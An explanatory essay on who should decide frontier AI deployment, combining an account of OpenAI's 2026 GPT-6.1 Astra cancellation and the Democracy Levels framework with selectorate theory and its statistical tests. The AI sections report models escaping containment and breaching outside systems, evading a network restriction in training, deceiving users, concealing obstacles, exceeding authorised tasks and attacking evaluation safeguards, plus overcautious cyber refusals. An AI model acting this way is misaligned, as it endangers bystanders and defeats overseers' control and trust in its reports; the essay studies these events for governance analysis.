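# Who should have a say in deploying frontier AI, and how the size of the deciding group matters

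## What is decided about frontier AI, and who decides it now

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* uses the word "frontier" for the model the company launched in November 2026. Deployment means putting an AI system to use, whether within the company that developed it, with selected customers or with the public.

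Frontier AI systems can affect people who have never bought anything from the companies that make them. Between July and September 2026, two OpenAI models escaped containment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for software developers, and another got into a database of Australia's health system, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Australian patients had no say in how OpenAI tested its models. Political theorists have long asked who should have a say in decisions with such wide effects, and what changes when more people have to agree.

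### Six separate decisions

A developer makes at least six decisions about a frontier model, and it can settle each one differently.

The developer decides whether to train a system at all. Training is the long computing process that gives a model its abilities, and problems can arise during it. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent with no permitted internet access got around a network restriction during training and reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, and the run stopped about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

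The developer also decides whether to release the finished model, who can use it, and what it may refuse to do. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reported that OpenAI tightened GPT-6.2's default refusals on cybersecurity and conceded that this would hamper some legitimate research. A company can also offer one model in several configurations and choose who gets the strongest capabilities. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes OpenAI's plan to keep the version with fewer cybersecurity refusals for a small group that it approves separately, under the name Daybreak Red.

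Another decision is whether to pause. After the September incident, OpenAI halted training, testing and tool use for its most powerful models. It had "only recently" resumed training by 17 November, after cutting the models off from the internet, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The sixth decision is who shares the gains. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion that month, so the sums involved are large.

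OpenAI has published its chain of command for the riskiest of these choices. The 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. A Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders makes recommendations, which can range from approving deployment to running more tests. These go to the company's leadership "for final decisions", as OpenAI put it when it updated the framework. A board committee, formed in May 2024 according to OpenAI (2025), oversees major releases.

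| Decision | Who holds it at OpenAI, late 2026 | Who else has a part |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to train a system | Company leadership | The Safety Advisory Group advises on safeguards (OpenAI) |
| Whether to release it, and to whom | Company leadership | The Safety Advisory Group recommends and a board committee oversees (OpenAI); outside testers supply results (thezvi) |
| What it may refuse | The company | Outside testers probe the limits (thezvi) |
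| Who gets its strongest capabilities | The company, by approving users one group at a time | Approved security teams use them (thezvi) |
| When to pause | The company | No outside body in the reported cases (Mint) |
| Who shares the gains | The company sets prices (Infobae) | Investors, through share structures that a later section covers |

Public authority applies to some of these rows. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and in September it signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Still, Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, calls the developers' voluntary commitments the mechanism that governs the most capable systems in practice. Rost rated six governance arrangements,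 from sentencing software in American courts to the developers' own promises, and acknowledges that the ratings are one analyst's judgement. The point about voluntary commitments does not depend on those ratings, and the events of September 2026 support it.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October 2026. On 28 September it announced that it would not (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Some outlets called this a pause. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) called it a cancellation, which has proved more accurate, since the next Astra model OpenAI released was GPT-6.2.

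The decision rested on internal tests. GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and Mint adds that it used external tools when this was unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on reporting its work to the user. She linked this to OpenAI having made the model less "lazy", meaning less inclined to give up when a task got hard, because a model that persists is also more likely to keep going when it should stop and ask.

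The bar for GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and by the company's account it was a high one. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a trap built from the hardest tasks of a hacking evaluation, in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned problem. With its production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra also drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation on more than 54,000 internal programming tasks. Yet the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulation, according to Mint. The tests differ, so both results can be right. But the release decision may depend on which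 results get more weight, and at OpenAI the company chooses how to weigh them.

Under the published decision chain, OpenAI's leadership would have made the decision on GPT-6.1, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group and oversight from the board committee. Rai and Mint both quote Jain on the reasons, but neither names the people who decided or mentions a regulator's order, a vote or a public consultation. The customers waiting for the model had no part in the decision, and nor did the people whose systems it might have reached. Many of them would probably have welcomed the outcome, but they had no way to secure it.

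On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol. Both meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and GPT-6.2 Astra is the first publicly released OpenAI model to meet the High threshold for AI self-improvement, the capacity to help build better AI. thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the two models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its users and developers intend, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for the release, has a section headed "Blocker Deception".

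That is close to one of the faults that led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the new model is much better in this respect or whether OpenAI accepted in November a fault it would not accept in September. Jain told the Wall Street Journal that GPT-6.1 had done worse on two safety evaluations, but the newspaper did not say which, as The Free Press Journal points out. thezvi argues that tests become more misleading as models get better at recognising them, so unchanged scores mean that safety has worsened.

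Observers also disagree about how widely OpenAI has now spread the dangerous capabilities. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* complains that the company put on open sale what it had limited to vetted security teams two weeks earlier. This is somewhat overstated, because ordinary customers get a version that has comparable underlying ability but refuses more. Infobae reports that OpenAI itself considers GPT-6.2 less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. The protection this gives depends on how well the refusals hold. In early tests, both new models were worse than GPT-6 Astra at resisting attempts to get round their rules, and OpenAI then adjusted the limits.

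### What "democratising AI" can mean

GPT-6.2 Astra costs developers 20% less than GPT-6 Astra did, which some people would call democratising AI. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) warn that the term is loaded, citing Seger and co-authors (2023), and note that people often use it to mean simply making AI open and accessible.

"Democratizing AI" can mean four things. Wider use means that more people can work with the system, for example because its price falls. Wider development means that more people can build or alter models, for example because a company publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it run. Shared profits means spreading the money through taxes, dividends or a public fund. Democratic governance means that people take part in the decisions themselves, with a kind of equality at an essential stage, according to a definition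 that Ovadya and colleagues borrow from philosophers.

The four meanings can conflict, and only the fourth, governance, concerns who decides. A company that publishes its model's weights widens development, but neither the company nor any electorate can then withdraw the model. Citizens with a real vote might choose to restrict use, for example by keeping the strongest hacking abilities from the general public. A firm could pay every adult a dividend while its chief executive alone decided what to release.

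### Who takes part, how many must agree, and what the result can do

We can compare ways of deciding by asking who may take part, how many of them must agree, and how much power the result has.

For GPT-6.1 Astra, the participants were insiders. The number who had to agree is unclear, because OpenAI refers only to its "Leadership", which could mean one person or ten. The next section discusses a theory from political science about who participates and how many must agree, built on the "selectorate" and the "winning coalition". The Safety Advisory Group's recommendation was advisory, so leadership could reject it, whereas leadership would have had to carry out a binding one. Who participates, how many must agree and whether the result is binding can vary independently. For example, a company might consult a million users and ignore them, or give three outside trustees a veto it could not override.

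Ovadya and colleagues have worked out the third question in most detail, in a scale they call the Democracy Levels. They based it on the levels of autonomy for self-driving cars, where control also passes from one party to another in steps. At the start, a "unilateral authority", such as a company or a regulator, holds all the power. The scale tracks how much of that power passes to a democratic process, such as an election or a panel chosen by lottery. Their running example is a set of rules on how far an AI system may try to persuade people.

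- At L0 the authority writes the rules alone.
- At L1 the process informs the authority. The company convenes a panel when it likes, chooses the topic, and interprets the recommendations as it sees fit.
- At L2 the participants write the actual rules, in a form ready to use. The company must adopt them by default, and can amend or veto them only through a procedure or criteria it fixed beforehand.
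- At L3 the company loses the veto. The rules bind it unless they prove infeasible, technically or legally, or fall outside the topic it set.
- At L4 the company also gives up control over when to ask. A condition agreed in advance, such as the planned deployment of a new model, starts a binding process automatically.
- At L5 the participants govern the process too. Through a system of checks and balances they decide when and how to hold such processes, within the area the company has handed over.

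L2 is advisory and L3 is binding, though L2 already constrains the authority, which must follow its own procedure to say no. Judging by the published accounts, the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra was an L0 decision. The Safety Advisory Group does not change that, because it is part of the company.

One organisation can be at several levels at once. Meta, the owner of Facebook, has an Oversight Board whose rulings on individual posts are at L4 because they bind the company, while its opinions on general policy are at L1 because they are advisory. Ovadya and colleagues add that the board wasn't designed to represent the public, so a high level is little evidence that the people deciding resemble the people affected. To assess that, they use a separate checklist covering the quality of the process (for instance, whether participants are representative and well informed), the authority's ability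 to bind itself, and the public's trust. They sensibly warn that moving up the levels with a poor process only binds everyone to a poor decision.

### Which decisions belong in a democratic process

Ovadya and colleagues see a stronger moral case for handing a decision to a democratic process when it affects third parties, for better or worse, when those people cannot reasonably opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the expense of the process. Their examples include the safety thresholds a model must meet before release. The GPT-6.1 decision fits all three conditions fairly well. The model's pricing fits them less well, since a customer who dislikes the price can usually go elsewhere.

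Ovadya leads the AI & Democracy Foundation, which promotes the framework, so the paper is advocacy, but Ovadya and colleagues do respond to critics. Some critics say users should choose for themselves which AI to use. That works for many choices, but not for bystanders such as the Australian patients, who were not choosing a chatbot. Others say regulation is the job of governments. Ovadya and colleagues agree that government action is crucial, but reply that companies have more direct access to the facts and can act faster, and that some governments are undemocratic. A third group holds that companies serve society best by serving their shareholders, which is plausible only where companies bear the cost of the harm they do.

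The objection about speed is harder to answer. Ovadya and colleagues reply that democratic processes need not be slow if people invest in better ones. But no panel could have convened in the two and a half hours it took to stop the training run of 20 September, so someone on duty has to have the power to stop a run. A wider group could decide beforehand which events must trigger a stop and what the company has to show before it starts again.

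## How the number of supporters a leader needs shapes policy

Selectorate theory is a political science theory about how the number of people whose support a leader needs affects what the leader does with power. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow developed it in papers from 1999 onwards and in the book *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). They wanted to know why leaders who bring peace and prosperity lose office while leaders who preside over corruption, war and misery keep it. They argue that corruption can be the best way for a leader to stay in office when that depends on the support of only a few people.

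Selectorate theory is about governments, but its reasoning applies wherever the person in charge can lose the job, including at a company deciding when to release a frontier AI system.

### The selectorate, the winning coalition and the money

In *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002) assume that every leader wants to stay in power, since nobody out of power can pursue any other political aim. Idealistic leaders therefore face the same pressure to keep power as corrupt ones.

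The selectorate, of size S, is everyone with a formal part in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, of size W, consists of the selectorate members whose support is enough to keep the leader in power. The leader controls revenue, R, spending some of it on rewards and keeping the rest for herself or her own projects.

W can be much smaller than S. According to *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (2001), an article by the same four authors, 197 barons and the pope could choose among three possible successors when Richard I of England died in 1199. Iraq under Saddam Hussein had universal adult suffrage, but Saddam needed only the support of the Republican Guard and his own clan. Bill Clinton's winning coalition in 1992 was about 43% of voters, or perhaps only the roughly 38% he needed to beat George Bush.

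Leaders can reward supporters with private goods, such as money, contracts or privileged access, which go only to supporters, or with public goods, such as safety or clean air, which benefit everyone. Many policies combine the two. A defence contract protects the whole country and also enriches the contractor, especially if the government awards it to a friend without open bidding. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues cite the political scientist Robert Bates on farming in Africa, where many governments bought crops at artificially low prices and then gave cheap loans, fertiliser and seed to the farmers they favoured. Higher prices would have helped every farmer, but governments could not have withheld them from their opponents.

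This is a very simplified picture of politics. It assumes that all members of the selectorate count equally and want the same things, and that all members of the coalition get equal shares of the private goods. *The Logic of Political Survival* acknowledges that reducing institutions to two numbers does "sacrifice detail and precision", but the resulting theory can apply to a monarchy, a military junta or a democracy without classifying the government first.

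### What a leader has to pay to keep her supporters

Suppose a leader can offer her supporters only money, and a challenger wants her job. He promises to split all the revenue, R, equally among the W members of his own coalition, so each would get R/W. To win, he has to lure away at least one of the leader's supporters.

That supporter can't count on receiving R/W. After taking power, the challenger will choose the W people he likes best from the S people available, and he may no longer want the person who helped him in. The supporter's chance of a place is W/S, so defecting is worth, on average:

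(R/W) × (W/S) = R/S

The leader's current supporters already have their places. She only has to pay each of them as much as defecting is worth, R/S, which costs her W·R/S altogether. She keeps:

R − W·R/S = R(1 − W/S)

If a leader has revenue of 1,000,000 and a selectorate of 1,000, defecting is worth 1,000 to a supporter. A leader who needs 10 supporters pays 10,000 and keeps 99% of the revenue, while a leader who needs 500 pays 500,000 and keeps 50%. Each supporter gets 1,000 in both cases, so the larger coalition costs the leader more only because it has more members.

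A larger selectorate helps the leader because more people could replace each supporter, which weakens the supporters' bargaining power. If S rose to 10,000 and W stayed at 10, defecting would be worth only 100 to each supporter, and the leader would keep 99.9% of the revenue.

### When a public good becomes the cheaper reward

Now suppose the leader can also build a flood barrier, which costs 100,000 and is worth 2,000 to each person. If she spent the same 100,000 on private payments, each supporter would get 100,000/W. Supporters prefer the barrier when

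2,000 > 100,000/W, which means W > 50.

Ten supporters would get 10,000 each in cash and would prefer the money, while a hundred would get only 1,000 each and would prefer the barrier. In general, supporters do better with a public good than with private payments once W exceeds the good's cost divided by its value to each person. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues give a smaller example with the same threshold, where a leader can divide $1,000 among her supporters or spend it on a public good worth $20 to each person.

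The leader with 100 supporters builds the barrier to please them, and it protects everyone else too. The leader with 10 supporters doesn't build it, even though it would be worth 2,000,000 to a country of 1,000 people, or 20 times its cost.

The option of providing a public good also changes what the leader has to pay, because the challenger can promise one too. In *Institutions, Incentives, and Power* (2023), a set of University of Chicago lecture slides, the challenger has to appeal to people who will probably end up outside his coalition, and they care more about public goods than the incumbent's secure supporters do. He therefore offers a public good once S exceeds the good's cost divided by its value to each person, whereas the incumbent offers it only once W exceeds that ratio.

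With a selectorate of 1,000, the challenger always promises the barrier. That leaves him 900,000 for private payments, which are worth 900 on average to someone considering defection. His offer, including the barrier, is worth 2,900 to that person, up from 1,000 when there was no barrier to promise. The incumbent then looks for the cheapest way to match that offer, and the formula R(1 − W/S) no longer gives the amount she keeps.

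| Supporters needed (W) | Leader keeps if she can offer only money | Cheapest way to match the challenger when the barrier is possible | Leader then keeps | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 990,000 | 2,900 in cash to each supporter | 971,000 | Nothing |
| 100 | 900,000 | The barrier, plus 900 in cash to each supporter | 810,000 | 2,000 |
| 500 | 500,000 | The barrier, plus 900 in cash to each supporter | 450,000 | 2,000 |

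At W = 50 the two methods cost the same, 145,000.

### What the full theory adds

In the full version in the 2002 paper, the contest for power repeats indefinitely, and leaders can buy public goods in any amount, so the mix of rewards shifts gradually as W grows instead of jumping at a threshold. People also have some "affinity" for each leader, such as friendship or a shared ideology. They know their affinity for the incumbent but learn their affinity for the challenger only after he takes office. He then drops the people with the least affinity, so nobody can rely on his promises.

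A challenger can still pay defectors generously once, at the moment he takes power. A supporter therefore compares a steady income from the incumbent with one large payment followed by a gamble. If affinities are very small, the incumbent has to spend an amount m in each round that satisfies:

v(m)/(1 − δ) = v(R) + δ/(1 − δ) × [(W/S) × v(m) + (1 − W/S) × u(m)]

Here v(m) is what a coalition member gains when the leader spends m, and u(m) is what an outsider gains from the public goods in that spending. The challenger spends everything, R, on his first payment, which is worth v(R) to a coalition member. Patience, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much people value the next round compared with this one. The left side is the value of staying loyal for good. The right side is the value of the first payment plus that of a future in which the defector has a W/S chance of a place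 in the new coalition.

If the leader in the earlier example can offer only money and δ is 0.9, she must spend about 101,000 a round when W is 10 and 182,000 when W is 500. If δ is 0.5, she must spend about 503,000 and 667,000 respectively. The 99% and 50% in the simple version are therefore poor estimates of how much a real leader could keep, but a larger W costs the leader more in both versions.

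These figures also show that patient supporters accept less, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that, if their theory is right, "patience is not a virtue". Patient supporters accept less because they put more weight on the secure place that only the incumbent can offer.

Voting rules that require a very large majority can protect the incumbent. In the full version of the model, a challenger has to reduce the incumbent's support below W and also gather at least W supporters. When W is more than about half of S, the incumbent can survive by blocking him from reaching W. If S is 1,000 and W is 900, she needs only 101 loyal people to do this. Above that point, raising W reduces the number of people she has to please, so she provides fewer public goods. A company that required a nine-tenths majority of shareholders to remove its chief executive would protect the chief executive in the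 same way.

The reversal disappears if a challenger can win without W supporters of his own, so the theory's predictions depend partly on the rule for removing a leader. In *Selectorate theory, the democratic peace, and public goods provision*, Arena and Nicoletti (2014) argue more broadly that the theory clearly predicts more public goods from leaders with broader support only because of "a few peculiar modeling choices" that its core assumptions do not justify. Whatever the modelling choices, a fixed sum gives each person less when more people share it, but how leaders respond to that is less certain. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, also dispute the statistics behind the original tests, which the next section covers.

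### Loyalty, and who prefers which numbers

The smaller the ratio W/S, the more loyal supporters are, because a defector is less likely to get a place in the next coalition. With W at 10 and S at 1,000, the chance is 1%. With W at 500, it is 50%. In the Soviet Union almost any citizen had a tiny chance of rising to prominence, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues argue that this let the ruling elite easily replace any disloyal member of the coalition.

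Members of a small coalition also have more to lose. In the flood barrier example, when the leader needs 10 supporters, each supporter gets 2,900 and an outsider gets nothing. When the leader needs 500, a supporter still gets 2,900 but an outsider gets 2,000, so losing a place in the coalition means losing only 900.

Loyalty also takes time to develop. A new autocrat's supporters don't yet know whether he will keep them, so he is vulnerable in his early years. As the people he keeps grow more confident of their places, they become less willing to risk those places by backing a challenger.

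The theory also implies that leaders, coalition members and outsiders want different institutions.

| Group | Preferred W | Preferred S |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | Small | Large |
| Members of the winning coalition | Either very small or large | Small |
| Everyone else | Large | Small |

A leader would most like a rigged election in which everybody can vote. Universal suffrage makes S as large as possible, and the rigging keeps W small. This may be part of why so many dictators hold elections.

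Coalition members always want a small selectorate, because it makes them harder to replace. Whether they want a larger coalition depends on its current size. In a very small coalition, each new member reduces everyone's share of private goods. In a larger one, that share is already small, and adding members forces the leader to spend more to keep the coalition together. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues apply this to monarchies. A king and a small court both want to keep the court small, but if the court grows beyond a certain size, its members start to favour further growth while the king still opposes it.

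People outside the coalition receive only public goods, so they want W to be large. They also want S to be small, even though many of them are outside the selectorate and might like to join it. A small selectorate weakens the loyalty of the leader's supporters, so the leader has to spend more on everyone. The theory counts only these material benefits and gives no value to having a vote for its own sake.

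### The people consulted and the people needed

A person belongs to the winning coalition only if the leader's position depends on that person's support, either alone or combined with the support of others. Consulting more people therefore does not enlarge the coalition unless the leader comes to depend on them.

The number of people who vote can also be a poor guide to W. In many Indian constituencies, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues described them in 2001, a local patron could deliver a bloc of votes, so party leaders had to satisfy the patrons more than the voters. On 0-to-1 scales, India generally scored between 0.90 and 0.95 for democracy but only 0.75 for coalition size. The researchers found the same pattern in Boss Tweed's New York and Mayor Daley's Chicago. Even without patrons, a prime minister may need the support of only a quarter of voters, because half the legislators can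 each be elected by half the voters in their constituency.

Consultation gives people less power than voting does. If a company surveys a million users about a new AI model, its chief executive may learn something useful and act on it out of conscience. But the users cannot remove the chief executive, so the survey does not change the chief executive's incentives. Widening the selectorate without widening the coalition could even make things worse. If a company made thousands more people eligible for a board that stayed the same size, each director would be easier to replace and so would have more reason to be loyal to whoever controlled appointments.

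A binding panel, at L3 on Ovadya and colleagues' scale, limits what the leader can do but has no power over who runs the company, so W stays the same. Its protection therefore lasts only as long as the leader cannot abolish or ignore the panel, and that may depend on the people whose support she needs.

People with no formal role can still influence policy if they can threaten the leader. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* adds the risk of revolution to the theory. In this version, a leader facing that risk may provide more public goods to appease potential rebels, or restrict freedom of assembly and information to stop them from organising. The leader's choice depends partly on where the government gets its revenue.

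The staff of an AI company could make a similar threat by agreeing to resign together, if the company needs them. *On selectorate theory and the narrowing window*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the theory to a future in which AI reduces the number of people leaders need. A later section examines this possibility.

All this makes W hard to count. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, which assesses how useful the theory is for autocracies, questions whether its key concepts help much where formal rules for replacing a leader don't exist or don't matter. Companies do have formal rules, but an investor or a group of engineers may have more power than those rules give them. A later section looks at who can in practice remove the heads of the main AI companies.

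### A hypothetical release decision

Imagine an AI company whose chief executive needs the support of 10 people, mostly directors and large investors. The company is about to release a powerful model and has $10 million to spend on one of two things. It can run extra safety tests, which would reduce the risk of cyberattacks and are worth $200 to each person they protect. Or it can give the 10 supporters' businesses early access to the model, which would be worth $1 million to each supporter.

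The tests are a public good and early access is a private good. If the tests protect a million people and are worth $200 to each, their total value is $200 million, 20 times their cost. But each of the 10 supporters would gain $1 million from early access and only $200 from the tests, so a chief executive who wants to keep the job has a strong reason to choose early access.

Doubling the number of supporters to 20 would hardly help, because each would still gain $500,000 from early access. In this example, the tests become the better reward only when W exceeds 50,000, far more people than sit on any board. A larger board might bring in people who know more or care more about the public, but it would not change the chief executive's incentives much.

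If the company surveyed a million users and 90% of them wanted the tests, the chief executive would still need only the same 10 people, who would still want early access. But if a majority of those users could dismiss the chief executive, W would be just over 500,000. Early access shared among that many people would be worth about $20 each, and the tests would be the cheaper way to stay in the job.

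A small group can still have good reasons to choose safety. Suppose one of the 10 supporters owns $50 million of shares in the company, and the tests would cut the chance of a ruinous accident by five percentage points. The tests are then worth $2.5 million to that supporter, more than early access. This reasoning could help explain why OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra even though no outside vote forced it to, although conscience or fear of regulators would also explain it. Insiders have much less reason to support tests when an accident would harm strangers without lowering the company's share price.

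A large coalition can also neglect people outside it. If the million users all lived in one country and wanted the model quickly, while most of the victims of an attack lived elsewhere, the users might vote against the tests. The chief executive would then need half a million supporters but would still have no reason to protect the victims.

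## What tests of the coalition-size theory found

Selectorate theory predicts that leaders who need more supporters will spend more on public goods and less on private favours. Researchers have tested this by comparing countries and by running small political contests in laboratories. Countries whose leaders need many supporters tend to be richer, healthier and freer, but political scientists disagree about whether the number of supporters is the reason.

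### How researchers put numbers on W and S

Nobody has a list of the people each ruler has needed, so researchers estimate W from a country's institutions. In 2001 Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues used Polity, a dataset covering almost every state since 1800. They gave a government one point for each of these features:

- The government is not military or partly military.
- The chief executive did not inherit the job or win it in a rigged, unopposed election.
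- The job is open to people outside a hereditary line.
- Stable political groups regularly compete for national influence.

Dividing the total by four gives a W score of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The S score is 0 if there is no legislature, 0.5 if its members inherit their seats or the ruler picks them, and 1 if the people elect them directly or indirectly.

Neither score is a count of people, so a country with a W score of 0.5 doesn't necessarily have twice as many essential supporters as one with 0.25. The gap between two neighbouring scores could represent a few hundred people or several million. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues called their measures "crude and primitive" but thought they were good enough to show the general pattern.

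The W score also correlates closely with an ordinary democracy score, at 0.83, where 1 would be a perfect match. The two match almost perfectly among the most and least democratic countries, but the correlation is 0.63 among those in between. Singapore under Lee Kuan Yew scored 0.75 for coalition size and only 0.40 for democracy, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues concede that the 0.75 may exaggerate how broad his government was. Countries like Singapore provide most of the evidence on whether W matters separately from democracy, but W is also hardest to judge in those countries.

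### What the theory's authors found

The 2001 article compared the 176 most democratic leaders since 1952 with 179 of the most autocratic. Income per person grew by an average of 3.04% a year under the democratic leaders and 1.78% under the autocratic ones. At those rates, an income of $500 would reach about $2,240 after 50 years in the democracies and $1,210 in the autocracies. (The article gives $4,480 for the democracies, which doesn't fit its growth rate.) The comparison sorted leaders by democracy, so it can't show whether W or something else about democracy made the difference.

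Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also examined whether bad policy helps leaders keep their jobs. They compared two groups of leaders. The first group avoided military conflict and led countries in the top quarter for income growth. The second led countries in the top quarter for black-market premiums, the extra that people pay for foreign currency above the official rate. A high premium lets well-connected people buy currency cheaply and resell it at a profit.

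| Coalition and record | Years until half have lost office | Years until three-quarters have | Years until nine-tenths have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large coalition, growth and peace | 4.5 | 8 | 12.5 |
| Large coalition, high black-market premium | 1.5 | 4 | 8 |
| Small coalition, growth and peace | 5 | 8.5 | 13.5 |
| Small coalition, high black-market premium | 4 | 10 | 19 |

Leaders with large coalitions lasted longer when they governed well. Leaders with small coalitions gained slightly from governing well in their early years, but the longest-lasting ones had high black-market premiums. This fits the theory, but another possible explanation is that leaders who are secure for other reasons can get away with more corruption.

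Ryan Kennedy's *Survival and Accountability* (2009) also examines how long leaders stay in power, and tests both W and W/S against it. *Selectorate theory*, a chapter of online course notes, presents his article as a critique.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also describe one ruler who had two different coalitions. Leopold II was king of Belgium from 1865 to 1909 and personally owned the Congo Free State from 1885 to 1908. In Belgium he depended on an elected government, and during his reign workers gained the right to strike and parliament passed laws to protect women and children. In the Congo he needed only the Force Publique, a private army of at most about 20,000. His regime there used slave labour to collect ivory and rubber, and may have killed as many as 10 million people. The same man ruled both places, so his character can't explain the contrast. But coalition size was not the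 only difference, because the Congolese were also colonial subjects living far from anyone in Europe who might have objected.

### The problem with the control variables

*The Logic of Political Survival* (2003) extended the tests to taxes, public spending, civil liberties, health, education and corruption. It reported that people in countries with the largest coalitions lived nearly 13.5 years longer than people in countries with the smallest, and that illiteracy was 20% to 40% lower.

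Clarke and Stone used the published data and code to rerun the tests in the book's two main chapters of results. The tests used regression, a statistical method that estimates how an outcome changes with one factor while holding others constant. Democracies might spend more on schools for reasons unrelated to W, so the original tests were designed to hold democracy constant. The regressions used the residual, the part of each country's democracy score that W and S could not predict, in place of the full score. This is called residualising.

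W and democracy usually rise together. A regression that includes both can't separate their effects where they overlap, so it bases its estimates only on the ways they differ. Once democracy has been reduced to the part unrelated to W, the regression attributes their shared effect entirely to W. Clarke and Stone proved that the resulting estimate for W is exactly the same as if democracy had been left out altogether.

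Their figures for national savings show how large the error can be. The book's method gave W an effect of +12.64. The bias from each residualised variable is the amount by which that variable rises with W, multiplied by its own effect on savings:

- Democracy: 1.01 × −7.74 = −7.82
- Income: 3.69 × 6.24 = 23.04

Together these come to 15.22, so the corrected effect is 12.64 − 15.22 = −2.58, which is slightly negative and too uncertain to distinguish from zero. For government spending as a share of national income, the correction changed the effect from +2.32 to −4.47. This result is statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce it, and it contradicts the theory.

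Clarke and Stone re-estimated 70 effects and found that 28 were no longer statistically significant and another five were significant in the opposite direction. The original method had exaggerated 64 of the 70. Its estimate for life expectancy was more than four times too large, so the 13.5 years would fall to less than three and a half. Its estimate for illiteracy was about three times too large.

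Countries with larger coalitions still had more investment, trade, doctors and measles immunisation, and these effects were at least as strong as before. The effect on political rights remained significant but shrank by at least half in one version of the test and by at least three-quarters in another. The results for economic growth and civil liberties, which the theory's proponents had treated as especially important tests, no longer supported it. Coalition size also had no significant effect on any of the book's three measures of private goods (black markets, construction and corruption). The evidence that small coalitions lead to favouritism was therefore weaker than the evidence that large ones lead to better public services.

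Poor data could also explain weak results, so Clarke and Stone tried another measure of W/S, drawn from the political scientist G. Bingham Powell's work on elections. Only two of 29 results supported the theory, while ten contradicted it and 17 were inconclusive.

### The reply, and why the two sides disagree

Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who developed the theory, accepted the criticism of residualising but not the conclusion critics drew from it. Their *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (2008) controlled for elements of democracy other than W. W had the predicted effect, and a statistically significant one, on 28 of 31 public and private goods. For 25 of the 31, it explained more of the variation between countries than the other elements did.

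The two sets of results probably differ because the two sides separated W from democracy in different ways. The W score is built largely from components of the Polity democracy score, so controlling for the whole democracy score, as Clarke and Stone did, also removes some of W. Controlling only for the rest of democracy leaves the shared components, such as competition for the top job, in W. But those components might improve policy for reasons other than the number of supporters a leader needs. Competition, for example, could also expose mistakes.

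Another disagreement is about causation. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues think large coalitions help produce a free press and civil liberties, which are normally considered part of democracy. If they are right, controlling for democracy hides some of W's effect. Clarke and Stone reply that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues should then have left democracy out openly, and could not also claim that W mattered after controlling for it. That seems right, and it means the book's original tests can't settle the question. The retest is better evidence, but it still compares countries that differ in many ways besides W.

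### A newer measure

More recent tests use a finer measure based on V-Dem, a project that surveys experts about political institutions in nearly every country, going back to 1789. The new W score averages four components, which Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) describe in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*: the independence of the body that runs elections, the independence of opposition parties, how easily people can form parties, and whether a family, the military or a single party controls the succession. The average is rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and can take thousands of values instead of five.

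In *A new indicator of coalition size*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) compared their new score with eight standard measures of regime type, using 30 measures of what governments provide. The new score generally fitted the data better, both across all countries and within democracies and non-democracies separately. This supports the theory more strongly than a simple contrast between democracies and dictatorships would. But the score's components still describe how open political competition is, and the number of supporters a leader needs is still a guess.

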